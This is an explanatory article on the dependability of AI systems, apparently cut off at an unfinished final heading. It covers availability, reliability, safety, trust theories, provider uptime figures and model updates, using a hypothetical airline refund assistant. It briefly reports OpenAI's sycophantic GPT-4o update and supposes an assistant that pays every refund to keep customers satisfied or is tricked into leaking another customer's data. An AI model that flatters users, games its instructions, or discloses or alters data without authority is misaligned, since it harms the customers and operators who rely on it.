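# Dependability as a basis for trusting AI systems: availability, reliability, safety, confidentiality, security and integrity

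## What dependability means for a computer system

In engineering, dependability is a computer system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It covers whether the system is up, whether its results are right, whether its failures hurt anyone, whether it leaks or corrupts information, and whether its owners can repair it. Engineers developed these ideas for conventional computers, including those that run cash dispensers, aircraft and nuclear plants. AI systems that answer customers, read private records and spend money raise the same concerns and some new ones.

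*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of dependability. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It requires grounds for the trust because trust in this field means only accepted dependence, and people can trust a bad system. But all real systems fail now and then, and this definition does not settle when a system stops being dependable. A second definition does, by describing dependability as the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. To apply it, an owner writes down which failures are acceptable and how often, then compares the failures that occur against those limits. The system is still dependable if its failures stay within the limits, and exceeding them is what the paper calls a dependability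 failure.

Three years earlier, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, had set the limits by what is acceptable to the users, and had also counted outages that last too long. The 2004 wording omits the users, so it leaves open who decides what is acceptable, a question on which an airline and its passengers could well disagree.

The ideas behind dependability are older than electronic computers. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell begin their history in 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended checking a computation by having separate computers repeat it, preferably by different methods. The first electronic machines, from the late 1940s, had such unreliable parts that builders duplicated circuits and compared the results, or triplicated them and used the majority result. In 1967 Avižienis combined techniques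 of this kind into the concept of a fault-tolerant system, one that keeps delivering correct service when part of it is faulty. Groups from the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on concepts and terminology in 1980, and Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985. A 1992 book added security as an attribute of dependability and covered deliberate, malicious faults as well as accidental ones. Until then dependability researchers had mostly studied accidental faults, while security researchers had mostly studied confidentiality.

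### Service, specification and boundary

In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other systems, whether those are programs, machines, people or the physical world. The system boundary separates it from those other systems. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it at that boundary. Its function is what it is meant to do, and its specification describes that function. Service is correct when it implements the function. Because the specification may describe the function wrongly, a system can meet its specification and still fail.

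In a hypothetical example, an airline puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers, read their bookings and pay refunds. Paying a refund cancels the ticket, so the assistant changes bookings as well as reading them. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The assistant also includes the airline's written instructions, a store of policy pages, a connection to the booking database, a payment tool and the servers that run it all. AI developers call this kind of assistant an agent because it carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems.

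The boundary belongs around the whole assembly rather than the model alone, because the airline's customer deals with the whole assembly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September of that year. The software news site InfoQ (2025) placed the bugs in the underlying infrastructure, the routing logic and the compilation pipelines, and noted that heavy load had caused none of them. Evaluating the model alone could have missed all three. For agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems (2026)* extends the assessment to stored state, permissions and actions.

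### From fault to failure

Suppose the airline stops refunding a certain discount fare. An employee updates the website but forgets the old policy page in the assistant's store. That page is a fault, the cause of the problems that follow. It may have no effect for weeks because no customer asks about the fare, and engineers call a fault in this condition dormant. When a customer asks for her money back, the assistant retrieves the old page, and its working text now contains the false statement that the fare is refundable. The fault is now active and has produced an error, which is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. The error spreads as the model works out an amount of $320 and drafts a payment order. The failure happens only when the money goes out, because until then the service delivered to the outside is still correct. The airline's accounting system then receives a record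 of a payment that should not exist. For that system, the assistant's failure is an external fault, which can cause new errors and failures there.

Many errors never cause a failure. The customer might close the chat before the payment, or the payment tool might check the order against the fare conditions in the booking database and refuse it. An attack is also a fault, a malicious one from outside the system, and it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the attack do harm.

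In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced this chain in 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The airline's case was similar, in that the booking database held the correct fare conditions all along. Restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. More often, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model did the annotation, and the runs came from two public research collections, so these figures are indications and not failure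 rates for agents in commercial use.

### The six attributes and the assistant's requirements

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell list six attributes of dependability. The 2004 paper lists five and covers the sixth, confidentiality, under security. Staff can check each attribute in the airline's assistant.

| Attribute | Definition | Requirement on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Available 99.5% of the year |
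| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | At most 1 wrong action per 1,000 requests |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | No refund above $500 without human approval |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | The assistant shows no customer's data to another customer |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alteration of a system or its data | The assistant changes no booking without that customer's authority |
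| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | No separate figure; slow repairs use up the permitted outage time |

Availability is a system's readiness for use when it is needed, and 99.5% availability permits about 44 hours of outage a year. Reliability is a system's ability to provide correct service without interruption, which engineers measure as the chance of no failure over a stated time or number of requests. The two can differ widely. For example, a service that drops out for one second in every minute is available more than 98% of the time, but it cannot run for two minutes without failing.

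Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. A wrong refund of $501 can therefore fall under the safety requirement, though it is hardly a catastrophe in the everyday sense. If a routine answer saves the airline $5 of staff time, a wrong payment of $500 costs a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues leave severity levels to be defined for each application, and the airline has set its threshold at $500.

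Security requires confidentiality, integrity and availability for authorised actions, all at the same time and against an attacker, so it does not have a row of its own. Someone who tricks the assistant into revealing a stranger's itinerary breaches confidentiality, someone who cancels the stranger's flight breaches integrity, and someone who floods the assistant with messages until customers cannot get through breaches availability. These properties can also fail separately. For example, an eavesdropper who copies data without altering it breaches confidentiality but not integrity.

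Two of the requirements are rates, and three are prohibitions that a single event would violate. Avižienis and colleagues treat every attribute as a matter of probability, because faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally safe or secure. The airline can reasonably demand zero unapproved refunds above $500, but evidence can only give it reason to think that such a refund is very unlikely.

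The requirements also conflict with one another. Human approval protects against large wrong payments, but it delays customers with valid claims, and at three in the morning there may be nobody to approve them. The numbers also mean little without operating conditions, which are the stated users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the numbers hold. Here the users are logged-in customers who type questions about the airline's own flights, and the assistant is connected to the policy store, the booking database and the payment tool.

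### Four means

Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods for achieving dependability into four groups. *Fault prevention* keeps faults out of the system. For example, the airline could generate its website and the assistant's policy store from one file, so that the two cannot disagree. *Fault tolerance* stops faults from causing failures. A guard, a separate component that checks each proposed payment while the system runs, would have blocked the $320 payment. *Fault removal* finds and corrects faults, for instance by asking the assistant about every fare before launch. *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures, and how much harm those failures will do.

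Prevention and tolerance provide dependability, while removal and forecasting give grounds to believe that the specification is adequate and that the system is likely to meet it. An airline that invested only in prevention and tolerance might have an excellent assistant but no way to justify trusting it. Evidence from removal and forecasting goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system meets a stated claim. Testing misses faults, corrections introduce new ones, and the guard is itself software that needs testing. Because none of the four methods is perfect, Avižienis and colleagues recommend combining them at every stage of design and construction.

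### What learned models change

A reviewer can check conventional software against the specification it was written to meet, but a language model often has no such specification. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models (2025)* notes that these models have no explicit specification, so what counts as a failure varies with the application and the people concerned. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models also lack a defined range of operating conditions, and that the number of possible uses makes their risks intractable to evaluate. An airline that uses such a model can specify its behavior more easily than the model's developer can, because the airline can define a narrow service and a short list of prohibitions.

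Even a careful list will have gaps. OpenAI described an example in May 2025, after it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The 2004 taxonomy calls this kind of omission a specification fault and warns that people may recognise it only through its consequences. The problem is old, but a specification for open-ended conversation can leave out far more.

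Training data creates a different difficulty, because a learned model's behaviour comes from examples and developers rely on it to carry over to new inputs. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, considers this role of data perhaps the most significant difference between checking a learned model and checking an ordinary program. The airline's model may have learned from the refund rules of dozens of carriers. When the airline's own instructions don't cover a case, the model may produce a competitor's rule, and the airline's engineers would find no faulty line of code to correct.

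A language model's output can also vary from one attempt to the next. Conventional software has faults that are hard to reproduce too, but a model's variation affects protections that engineers take for granted. A payment system commonly prevents double payment by attaching a key to each request and ignoring any repeat with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent retries, its model writes the request afresh, so the content may differ and the key may no longer match. If the first refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the customer could receive $320 twice.

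Finally, the internals of machine-learned components are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a critical system has always rested on a thorough understanding of its design, supported by testing. They consider that understanding infeasible at present for machine learning. They therefore propose trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, some of them conventional software simple enough to analyse fully. On this view, an AI system must rely on fault tolerance for much of the dependability that an aircraft's flight computer gets from fault prevention.

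### Other names for the same thing

Writers on AI seldom use the word "dependability". Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they tend to use "safety" for the property a system should have in general and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. In dependability engineering, safety is one attribute among several and trustworthiness is a synonym for dependability. Wing uses "trustworthy" to cover reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability, and for AI she adds fairness, transparency and other properties. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems (2026)* uses the same word for properties ranging from safety to accountability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)* uses "reliability" for a group of properties that includes safety, partly because "dependability" would emphasize availability and maintainability, which the paper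 leaves out. Terms for the chain of failure also vary. In the international vocabulary that Khlaaf adopts, an error may be a person's mistaken action and a fault is its manifestation in the software, which reverses the order of the first two links.

Some of these differences are harmless, but Khlaaf objects strongly to one. She argues that AI developers have come to equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend, whereas safety engineers also look for harm the system can do while meeting that intent. For example, if the airline instructed its assistant to keep customers satisfied, the assistant could follow that instruction very well by paying every refund requested, but the airline would lose money.

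## Whether dependability is enough to justify trust

Trust, in the engineering sense, is one system's dependence on another at a level that someone judges acceptable. Avižienis and colleagues define the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot make A fail. The judgement that dependence is acceptable may be explicit, as in a contract, or unthinking, or even unwilling, when A has no alternative to B.

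The usual rule is that a system should be dependable enough to justify how much others depend on it. Whether it meets that standard is therefore partly determined by how it is used. Suppose the airline's assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000. That is good enough for a passenger who asks which terminal to go to, because she will see the right one on signs at the airport. It may not be good enough for a passenger who asks whether she can skip the first leg of her ticket and still fly the second, since a wrong answer could leave her stranded.

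According to Avižienis and colleagues, when system B is not dependable enough for system A, A's owner can improve B, depend on it less, or add ways of tolerating its failures. They measure A's trust in B by how much A lacks protection against those failures. In this sense, an airline that pays every refund the assistant orders trusts it more than one that checks each order against the fare conditions.

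### Dependability, evidence and attitude

Whether trust in a system is justified depends on how dependable the system is, the evidence for this, and the user's attitude. Any of these can be present without the others. For example, a customer service assistant might be excellent from its first day, but before anyone has tested it, nobody has good grounds for relying on it, and cautious customers may keep ringing the call centre.

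A system can also stop being dependable while the evidence for its dependability stays the same. If the assistant passes its tests in March and its policy store goes out of date in April, the test report is unchanged, but the assistant now gets refunds wrong and customers have stopped believing it.

Other customers may trust a poor, untested assistant because it is fluent and polite. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people often treat systems that use language well as if they were human, and trust them spontaneously. Developers encourage that trust and, to some extent, earn it. But trust does not change how often a system fails. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a user who judges an AI system well can make better use of it, but this does not make the system more accurate or reliable.

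### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Researchers who study people at work have a different account of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person who trusts. The willingness must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. People differ in their general readiness to trust, and beyond that their trust depends on three qualities they see in the other party:

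- Ability is competence in a particular domain. An excellent analyst may be a poor choice for calling an important customer.
- Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. It is a moral quality close to honesty, and has nothing to do with the dependability attribute of the same name, the absence of improper alteration.

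Ability is fairly close to reliability in a stated task. The other two qualities go beyond reliability, because Mayer and colleagues hold that predictable behaviour is not enough for trust. They give the example of a manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict what he will do, so they keep bad news to themselves.

The airline's assistant could have a similar defect. Suppose it is instructed to offer a voucher and to mention cash only if the customer asks, and it follows these instructions without mistakes. It is dependable by the airline's specification, but a customer who is entitled to cash still has good reason not to trust it. Counting failures would not reveal this problem, because the assistant has done what was specified. The airline could add a requirement that the assistant explain the right to cash first, and staff could test for it. This would secure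 the conduct the customer needs, though it would not make the assistant wish the customer well. Much of what benevolence adds to dependability is therefore a question of whose interests the specification protects.

Mayer and colleagues set out to explain why people trust, and their three qualities describe how the trusted party is perceived. A swindler who seems capable, kind and honest would score highly on all three. The model therefore identifies more things a customer may want evidence about, but it doesn't supply that evidence.

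### Calibrated and warranted trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar equipment. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that also depends on other things. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on something because they lack a workable alternative, as Singh and Mayer note in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. If the airline closed its telephone line, use of the assistant would rise whether or not customers trusted it. Avižienis and colleagues would count this unwilling dependence as trust, but Mayer and colleagues would not, because they require willingness.

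Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

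Trust should also be specific to each function. Suppose the assistant answers 99.9% of baggage questions correctly but only 90% of refund questions, and a customer expects about 95% on both. Her trust is roughly right on average, but she relies too much on its refund answers and too little on its baggage answers.

Calibration compares trust with capability but does not explain how the two came to match. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by defining trust relative to a contract, meaning a stated account of what the system will do. A system is trustworthy to the contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Her trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Under the paper's hypothetical test, her trust is warranted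 if it would change as a result of someone altering the system's ability to keep the contract.

A customer might trust an AI assistant because she likes its name. If the assistant is very good, her trust is calibrated, but it is unwarranted because she would trust a bad assistant just as much. Another customer trusts the assistant because an independent auditor tested it on several hundred refund cases and published the errors. If the assistant had been worse, the auditor would probably have found more errors, and she would have trusted it less.

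The same test applies to evidence. If the airline's trial contains only easy questions that a faulty assistant would also answer correctly, passing it doesn't justify trust in the assistant. Trusting a system "justifiably", as in the original definition of dependability, therefore requires evidence that would have looked different if the system were undependable.

### Whether people can trust a machine

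Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust involves motives or answerability. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance, and Mark Ryan applied the distinction to AI in 2020. On this view, reliance needs only an expectation about behaviour. Someone who relies on a shelf to hold her books will be disappointed if it gives way, but she will not feel betrayed.

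*On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* (Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, 2023) identifies two forms of the objection. One holds that trust must include the possibility that the person who trusts will feel betrayed. The other holds that whoever is trusted must have qualities such as willingness or morality. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust also supports the objection, since it covers only parties whom the truster sees as acting of their own will.

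People seem to treat trust in machines differently from trust in other people. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another person, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they seemed to others affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated to the machine. Trust between people is mutual in a way that trust in a pump controller is not, because the controller forms no opinion of its operator. The result shows that people delegate differently to people and machines, but it doesn't show that only one of the two attitudes deserves to be called trust.

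One reply is to place the trust in the people and institutions behind the machine. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but say that it embodies those of its designers. Singh and Mayer (Mayer helped create the 1995 model) assess the AI together with the organisation that uses it. They warn that talk of an AI's own beliefs and goals can hide what people and organisations contribute. In their example, a bank's system favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who disapprove of this may see the system as benevolent towards people like them but lacking in integrity. Both judgements are about the bank and its system together. Similarly, a customer cheated of a cash refund can hold the airline answerable. Legal responsibility, covered in a later section, also falls on people and organisations.

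Biccheri and colleagues offer another reply, which defines trust without motives. In a relation they call instrumental dependence, a person depends on a thing or another person when her goal can be satisfied only through an event in which that thing or person takes part. A passenger depends on the assistant for her refund in the same way as she would depend on a clerk. Trust adds vulnerability, because she stops pursuing the goal herself and hands over power to whoever or whatever pursues it for her. Biccheri and colleagues conclude that "trustworthiness" and "dependability" name the same property and that the choice between them is largely a matter of wording.

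They concede that people form very different emotional bonds with humans and with artefacts, and look for different qualities in them. A defender of the objection would answer that the word "trust" was supposed to mark those differences. But the disagreement barely affects the engineering account, because accepted dependence requires no motive in the thing depended on. It does show that dependability leaves out any duty to put things right. A dependable assistant gives the passenger grounds to expect her refund, but that duty, if there is one, belongs to the airline.

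### Agents with broad discretion

The case against treating dependability as enough is stronger when an agent decides for itself what to do. Suppose the airline tells the assistant to get stranded passengers home, and lets it rebook flights, buy seats on other carriers and pay for hotels. The assistant might route someone through a country he has no visa to enter, or put a mother and her young child on different planes, and no specification could list every such mistake.

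Bloomfield and Rushby count departures from expected behaviour as failures of dependability even if nobody wrote the expectation down, so an unlisted mistake, such as separating a mother from her child, can still count. But the evidence for dependability can miss such failures, because staff cannot test for mistakes that have not occurred to them. They may also disagree about borderline results, such as a cheap hotel forty miles from the airport.

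With a human employee, the airline would rely on judgement and character to fill such gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby call this interpersonal trust and, following the security specialist Bruce Schneier, distinguish it from social trust. People have interpersonal trust in a friend who posts a letter for them, because they know how the friend thinks, and social trust in the postal service, because rules, management and law constrain it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that only social trust is appropriate for AI. Developers train language models to behave well, but nobody can predict when that training will fail.

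In one impressive reported demonstration, ChatGPT was asked to act as an assistance robot helping a woman who was leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand near a car park. It explained why offering to carry some bags was better than taking the child's hand. A travel agent needs this kind of judgement, but one good answer does not establish how often bad ones would occur.

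Bloomfield and Rushby make social trust precise by adopting Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract. If the contract sets the requirements and a breach has harmful consequences, being trustworthy under the contract looks very much like being dependable. This works well for the assistant's refunds. A general-purpose system needs a much broader contract, and one model they consider is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training. They would want a separate, assured guard to enforce it. But a guard cannot apply a broad principle without understanding the situation. For example, when someone asks a language model to rewrite a text, the guard may be unable to tell whether the person is a non-native speaker improving her own work or a student plagiarising someone else's. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such general rules can support only weak assurance.

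Reputation offers another form of control. Online marketplaces already score sellers and drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest programming AI systems to value such scores and adjust their behaviour to raise them. People would need a way to identify which system produced a given result, and protection against raters who conspire to reward harmful behaviour. Scores could also miss harm that users don't notice, since a passenger who never learns that she was entitled to cash may still give the assistant five stars.

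Rare failures also limit what a record of past behaviour can show. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example from Koopman that compares two systems, each of which has a serious failure about once in a million uses. One has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, practically all of the first system's faults will have appeared, but only about 1% of the second's. The two would have similar reputations up to that point, but if their owners then corrected the known faults, the first could become much safer while the second would barely improve.

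The airline can still limit what it leaves to the assistant's judgement. It can cap spending per passenger, forbid splitting a family's booking and require approval for any route through a third country, and it can gather evidence that these limits hold. It accepts that, within these limits, it depends on choices it cannot fully specify. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, the ability to recover after a failure, where the consequences of failure are tolerable. A badly chosen hotel is tolerable because the airline can pay for another room.

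## Availability, repair and model updates

Engineers usually calculate a system's long-run availability, *A*, from two averages:

*A* = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs correctly before it fails. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until correct service resumes. If the airline's assistant runs for 199 hours on average and then takes one hour to restore, its availability is 199/200, or 99.5%, which just meets the requirement of at most 43.8 hours of outage a year.

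The same 99.5% could mean a one-hour outage every eight days or a single outage of nearly two days a year, so the airline may also want a limit on the longest outage. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures would raise availability to about 99.75%.

The measured repair time for an outage depends on whether it is counted from the rise in user complaints or from the start of the provider's investigation. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, trace a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. User complaints began to climb at about 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, identified the problem at 20:39, had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the incident resolved at 20:56. Chu and colleagues count three hours from the start of the investigation, but for users the outage lasted closer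 to three and a half, and nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI identified the problem.

### Responding and responding correctly

Availability means readiness for *correct* service, but a simple monitor checks only whether a service replies. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined serious incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of them, the service returned invalid output without any error message. Some models produced poor or meaningless text, and some content filters let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often had to report such incidents. Across a wider set of incidents, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of those in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

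If the assistant produces gibberish for an hour, that is an outage even if it replies to every request, whereas a single wrong answer is a reliability failure. To detect such outages, the airline could send the assistant a few questions with known answers every ten minutes and count the time as downtime when the answers are wrong. This check would miss a fault that affects only one discount fare.

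### Measured uptime

Most published availability figures for language model services come from the providers. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the availability of its Claude API, which lets other companies' software use its models, at around 99.05%. The institute calls this substandard for enterprise use. The figure then rose to 99.17% on Anthropic's status page on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and to 99.46% on 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures for both Anthropic and OpenAI in early September.

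| 90 days to | Service | Reported uptime | Equivalent outage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Claude API | 99.05% | 20.5 hours | Uptime Institute |
| 10 June 2026 | Claude API | 99.17% | 17.9 hours | Anthropic |
| 26 August 2026 | Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 hours | Anthropic |
| 4 September 2026 | Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours | Notebookcheck |
| 4 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours | Notebookcheck |
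| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours | Notebookcheck |

The four Claude figures cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. They are also averages that may not match any one customer's experience. According to OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), the company's availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types. Chu and colleagues report that OpenAI also counts a partial outage, which affects a minority of users, at about 30% of its length. If the airline is in that minority for 100 minutes, it loses 100 minutes of service but the official record counts about 30, so the airline needs its own log.

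ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an independent analysis of user complaints about four major AI apps. Days on which complaints about an app exceeded ten times its median rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Growth in use may explain part of the rise, since more users file more complaints.

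In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, averaging 2.8 hours, while OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. In data up to August 2024, Chu and colleagues had also found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Wu's figures can't be used to calculate availability, because a disruption may affect only one model or tool and the count leaves out disruptions shorter than an hour.

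Of the disruptions for which model developers stated a cause, Wu attributes 27% to upstream cloud suppliers, 20% to deployment or configuration changes and 19% to overload. But 95% of the vendors' status reports give no cause, so these percentages describe a small and perhaps unusual minority of disruptions.

A provider's engineers can see more about its failures than outsiders can. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% in the infrastructure beneath it. Automated monitoring detected about 74%. Attackers can also exhaust a service's capacity, which the section on security covers.

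### Two providers

The airline's 99.5% requirement applies to the whole assistant and allows about 44 hours of outage a year. A model provider with 99.5% availability would use up all of those hours. If the booking database and the payment tool are each available 99.9% of the time, they add another 17.5 hours, for a total of about 61 unless some outages coincide. The airline could therefore connect the assistant to a second provider and switch to it whenever the first one fails.

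Suppose both providers have 99.5% availability and fail independently. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which comes to about 13 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause that stops both at once. If *u* is the fraction of time each provider is down and *c* is the shared part of that downtime, the fraction of time when both are down is approximately

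*cu* + (1 − *c*)²*u*²

With *u* = 0.005 and *c* = 0.1, shared outages last 4.4 hours a year and chance overlaps add about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, roughly 20 times what it would be if the providers failed independently.

Both results assume that switching is instant and never fails. If each outage lasted an hour, the first provider would fail about 44 times a year. If each switch took two minutes, switching alone would add almost an hour and a half of downtime a year. The results also assume that the second model does the work as well as the first. To check this, the airline would have to test its refund rules, instructions and tools on both models, even if the second handles customers for only 44 hours a year.

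The tenth is an illustrative figure, and an outside customer would struggle to find the true one. Notebookcheck reported that on 3 September 2026 an incident affected ChatGPT from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and another affected several Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16. The two overlapped for 78 minutes, about six times the overlap expected in a whole year if two services with 99.5% availability failed independently. xAI's Grok also had an incident that day. These were periods of increased errors, not necessarily complete outages, and incidents on a single day cannot prove a common cause. Some news reports blamed a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's official history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a reason.

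Two suppliers may also sell the same model. Using both protects the airline if one supplier's servers fail, but a fault in the model would affect both services. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

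However, with 4.6 hours of downtime a year from the two providers and 17.5 from the database and payment tool, the airline's assistant would be out for about 22 hours, well within its limit of 43.8. Ignoring the time spent switching, it would stay within the limit until nearly 60% of the providers' downtime was shared.

A fallback that uses no language model, such as a refund form that staff process by hand, would not depend on any model supplier. Identifying which tasks need the model at the moment of service also helps. Wu compared AI outages with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, but programs already running kept trading as usual. Similarly, if the airline published its baggage rules as ordinary web pages, customers could still read them while the assistant was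 down. The assistant may also need to stop deliberately when it cannot act safely, and the section on assurance cases discusses this conflict between availability and safety.

### Repairing an AI system

Maintainability affects availability because it determines how long repairs take. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts retraining, revised policies and narrower permissions as repairs. The right one for the airline depends on the fault. If the assistant pays refunds because of an out-of-date policy page, an employee can replace the page in minutes. If the page is right but the model misreads it, the airline can quickly change the assistant's instructions. But the same instructions accompany every request, so a sentence added to fix refunds may alter answers about baggage.

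Retraining changes the model itself. It can correct behaviour that instructions fail to suppress, but it takes longer and may disrupt behaviour that was previously correct. An airline that rents its model may also have to ask the provider to do it.

Tighter permissions limit the harm while the fault remains. The airline could remove the assistant's access to the payment tool and still let it answer questions. Customers would temporarily lose part of the service, but the assistant would issue no more wrong refunds.

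Rollback restores an earlier version of the model, the instructions or the surrounding software. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents in their study, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes and rollbacks 15.2%. Engineers under pressure restored the service first and looked for the underlying fault later. Rollback works only if the earlier version still exists and is still compatible with the systems around it. It cannot recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

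Generative AI services took about 70% longer to restore than other cloud services in the same study, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65. Microsoft's policy prevented the researchers from giving the times in hours. One reason for the delay is that failures are hard to diagnose, since strange output can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's misuse. The monitoring tools were also immature. The data end in early 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

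### When the provider changes the model

A provider can replace or modify a model while the service stays up. The airline would see no outage and would have changed nothing itself, but its test results would come from a model that no longer answers its customers.

Users can detect such changes by repeatedly sending the same very short request and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next pieces of text. A shift beyond the usual noise suggests that the model or the software running it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model connections at ten providers for more than four months. The checks found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per connection per year. The rate ranged from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, a company that hosts models. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with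 $146 and $332 for two rival methods. The technique works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and it can't determine whether a change made the answers worse.

Customers can often prevent part of the problem by version pinning, which means requesting a specific version of a model instead of the newest one. Pinning fixes the model but not necessarily the filters, hardware and software around it. For example, the three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 did so without a new model version. A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. After that, requests may fail, which is an outage, or go to a successor that behaves differently. If the airline needs six weeks to test a successor, it has to start at least six weeks before the retirement date.

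Under change control, the airline records what it is altering for each change, names someone to approve it, tests the new configuration, releases it to a few customers first and keeps the old one ready for rollback. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. Those results become out of date when the model, the stored documents or the tools change, and the owner must then retest whatever the change may have affected.

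The amount of retesting depends on the change. After correcting a policy page, the airline should test questions about the fares it covers. After installing a new version of the payment tool, it should test refunds, including a case where a confirmation is lost and the request is retried. A replacement model could alter anything, so the airline should repeat the full set of tests. It should run at least a sample of them if the model's probabilities shift without explanation. Old tests remain useful after their results have expired, because rerunning them shows which answers have changed.

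### Update opacity

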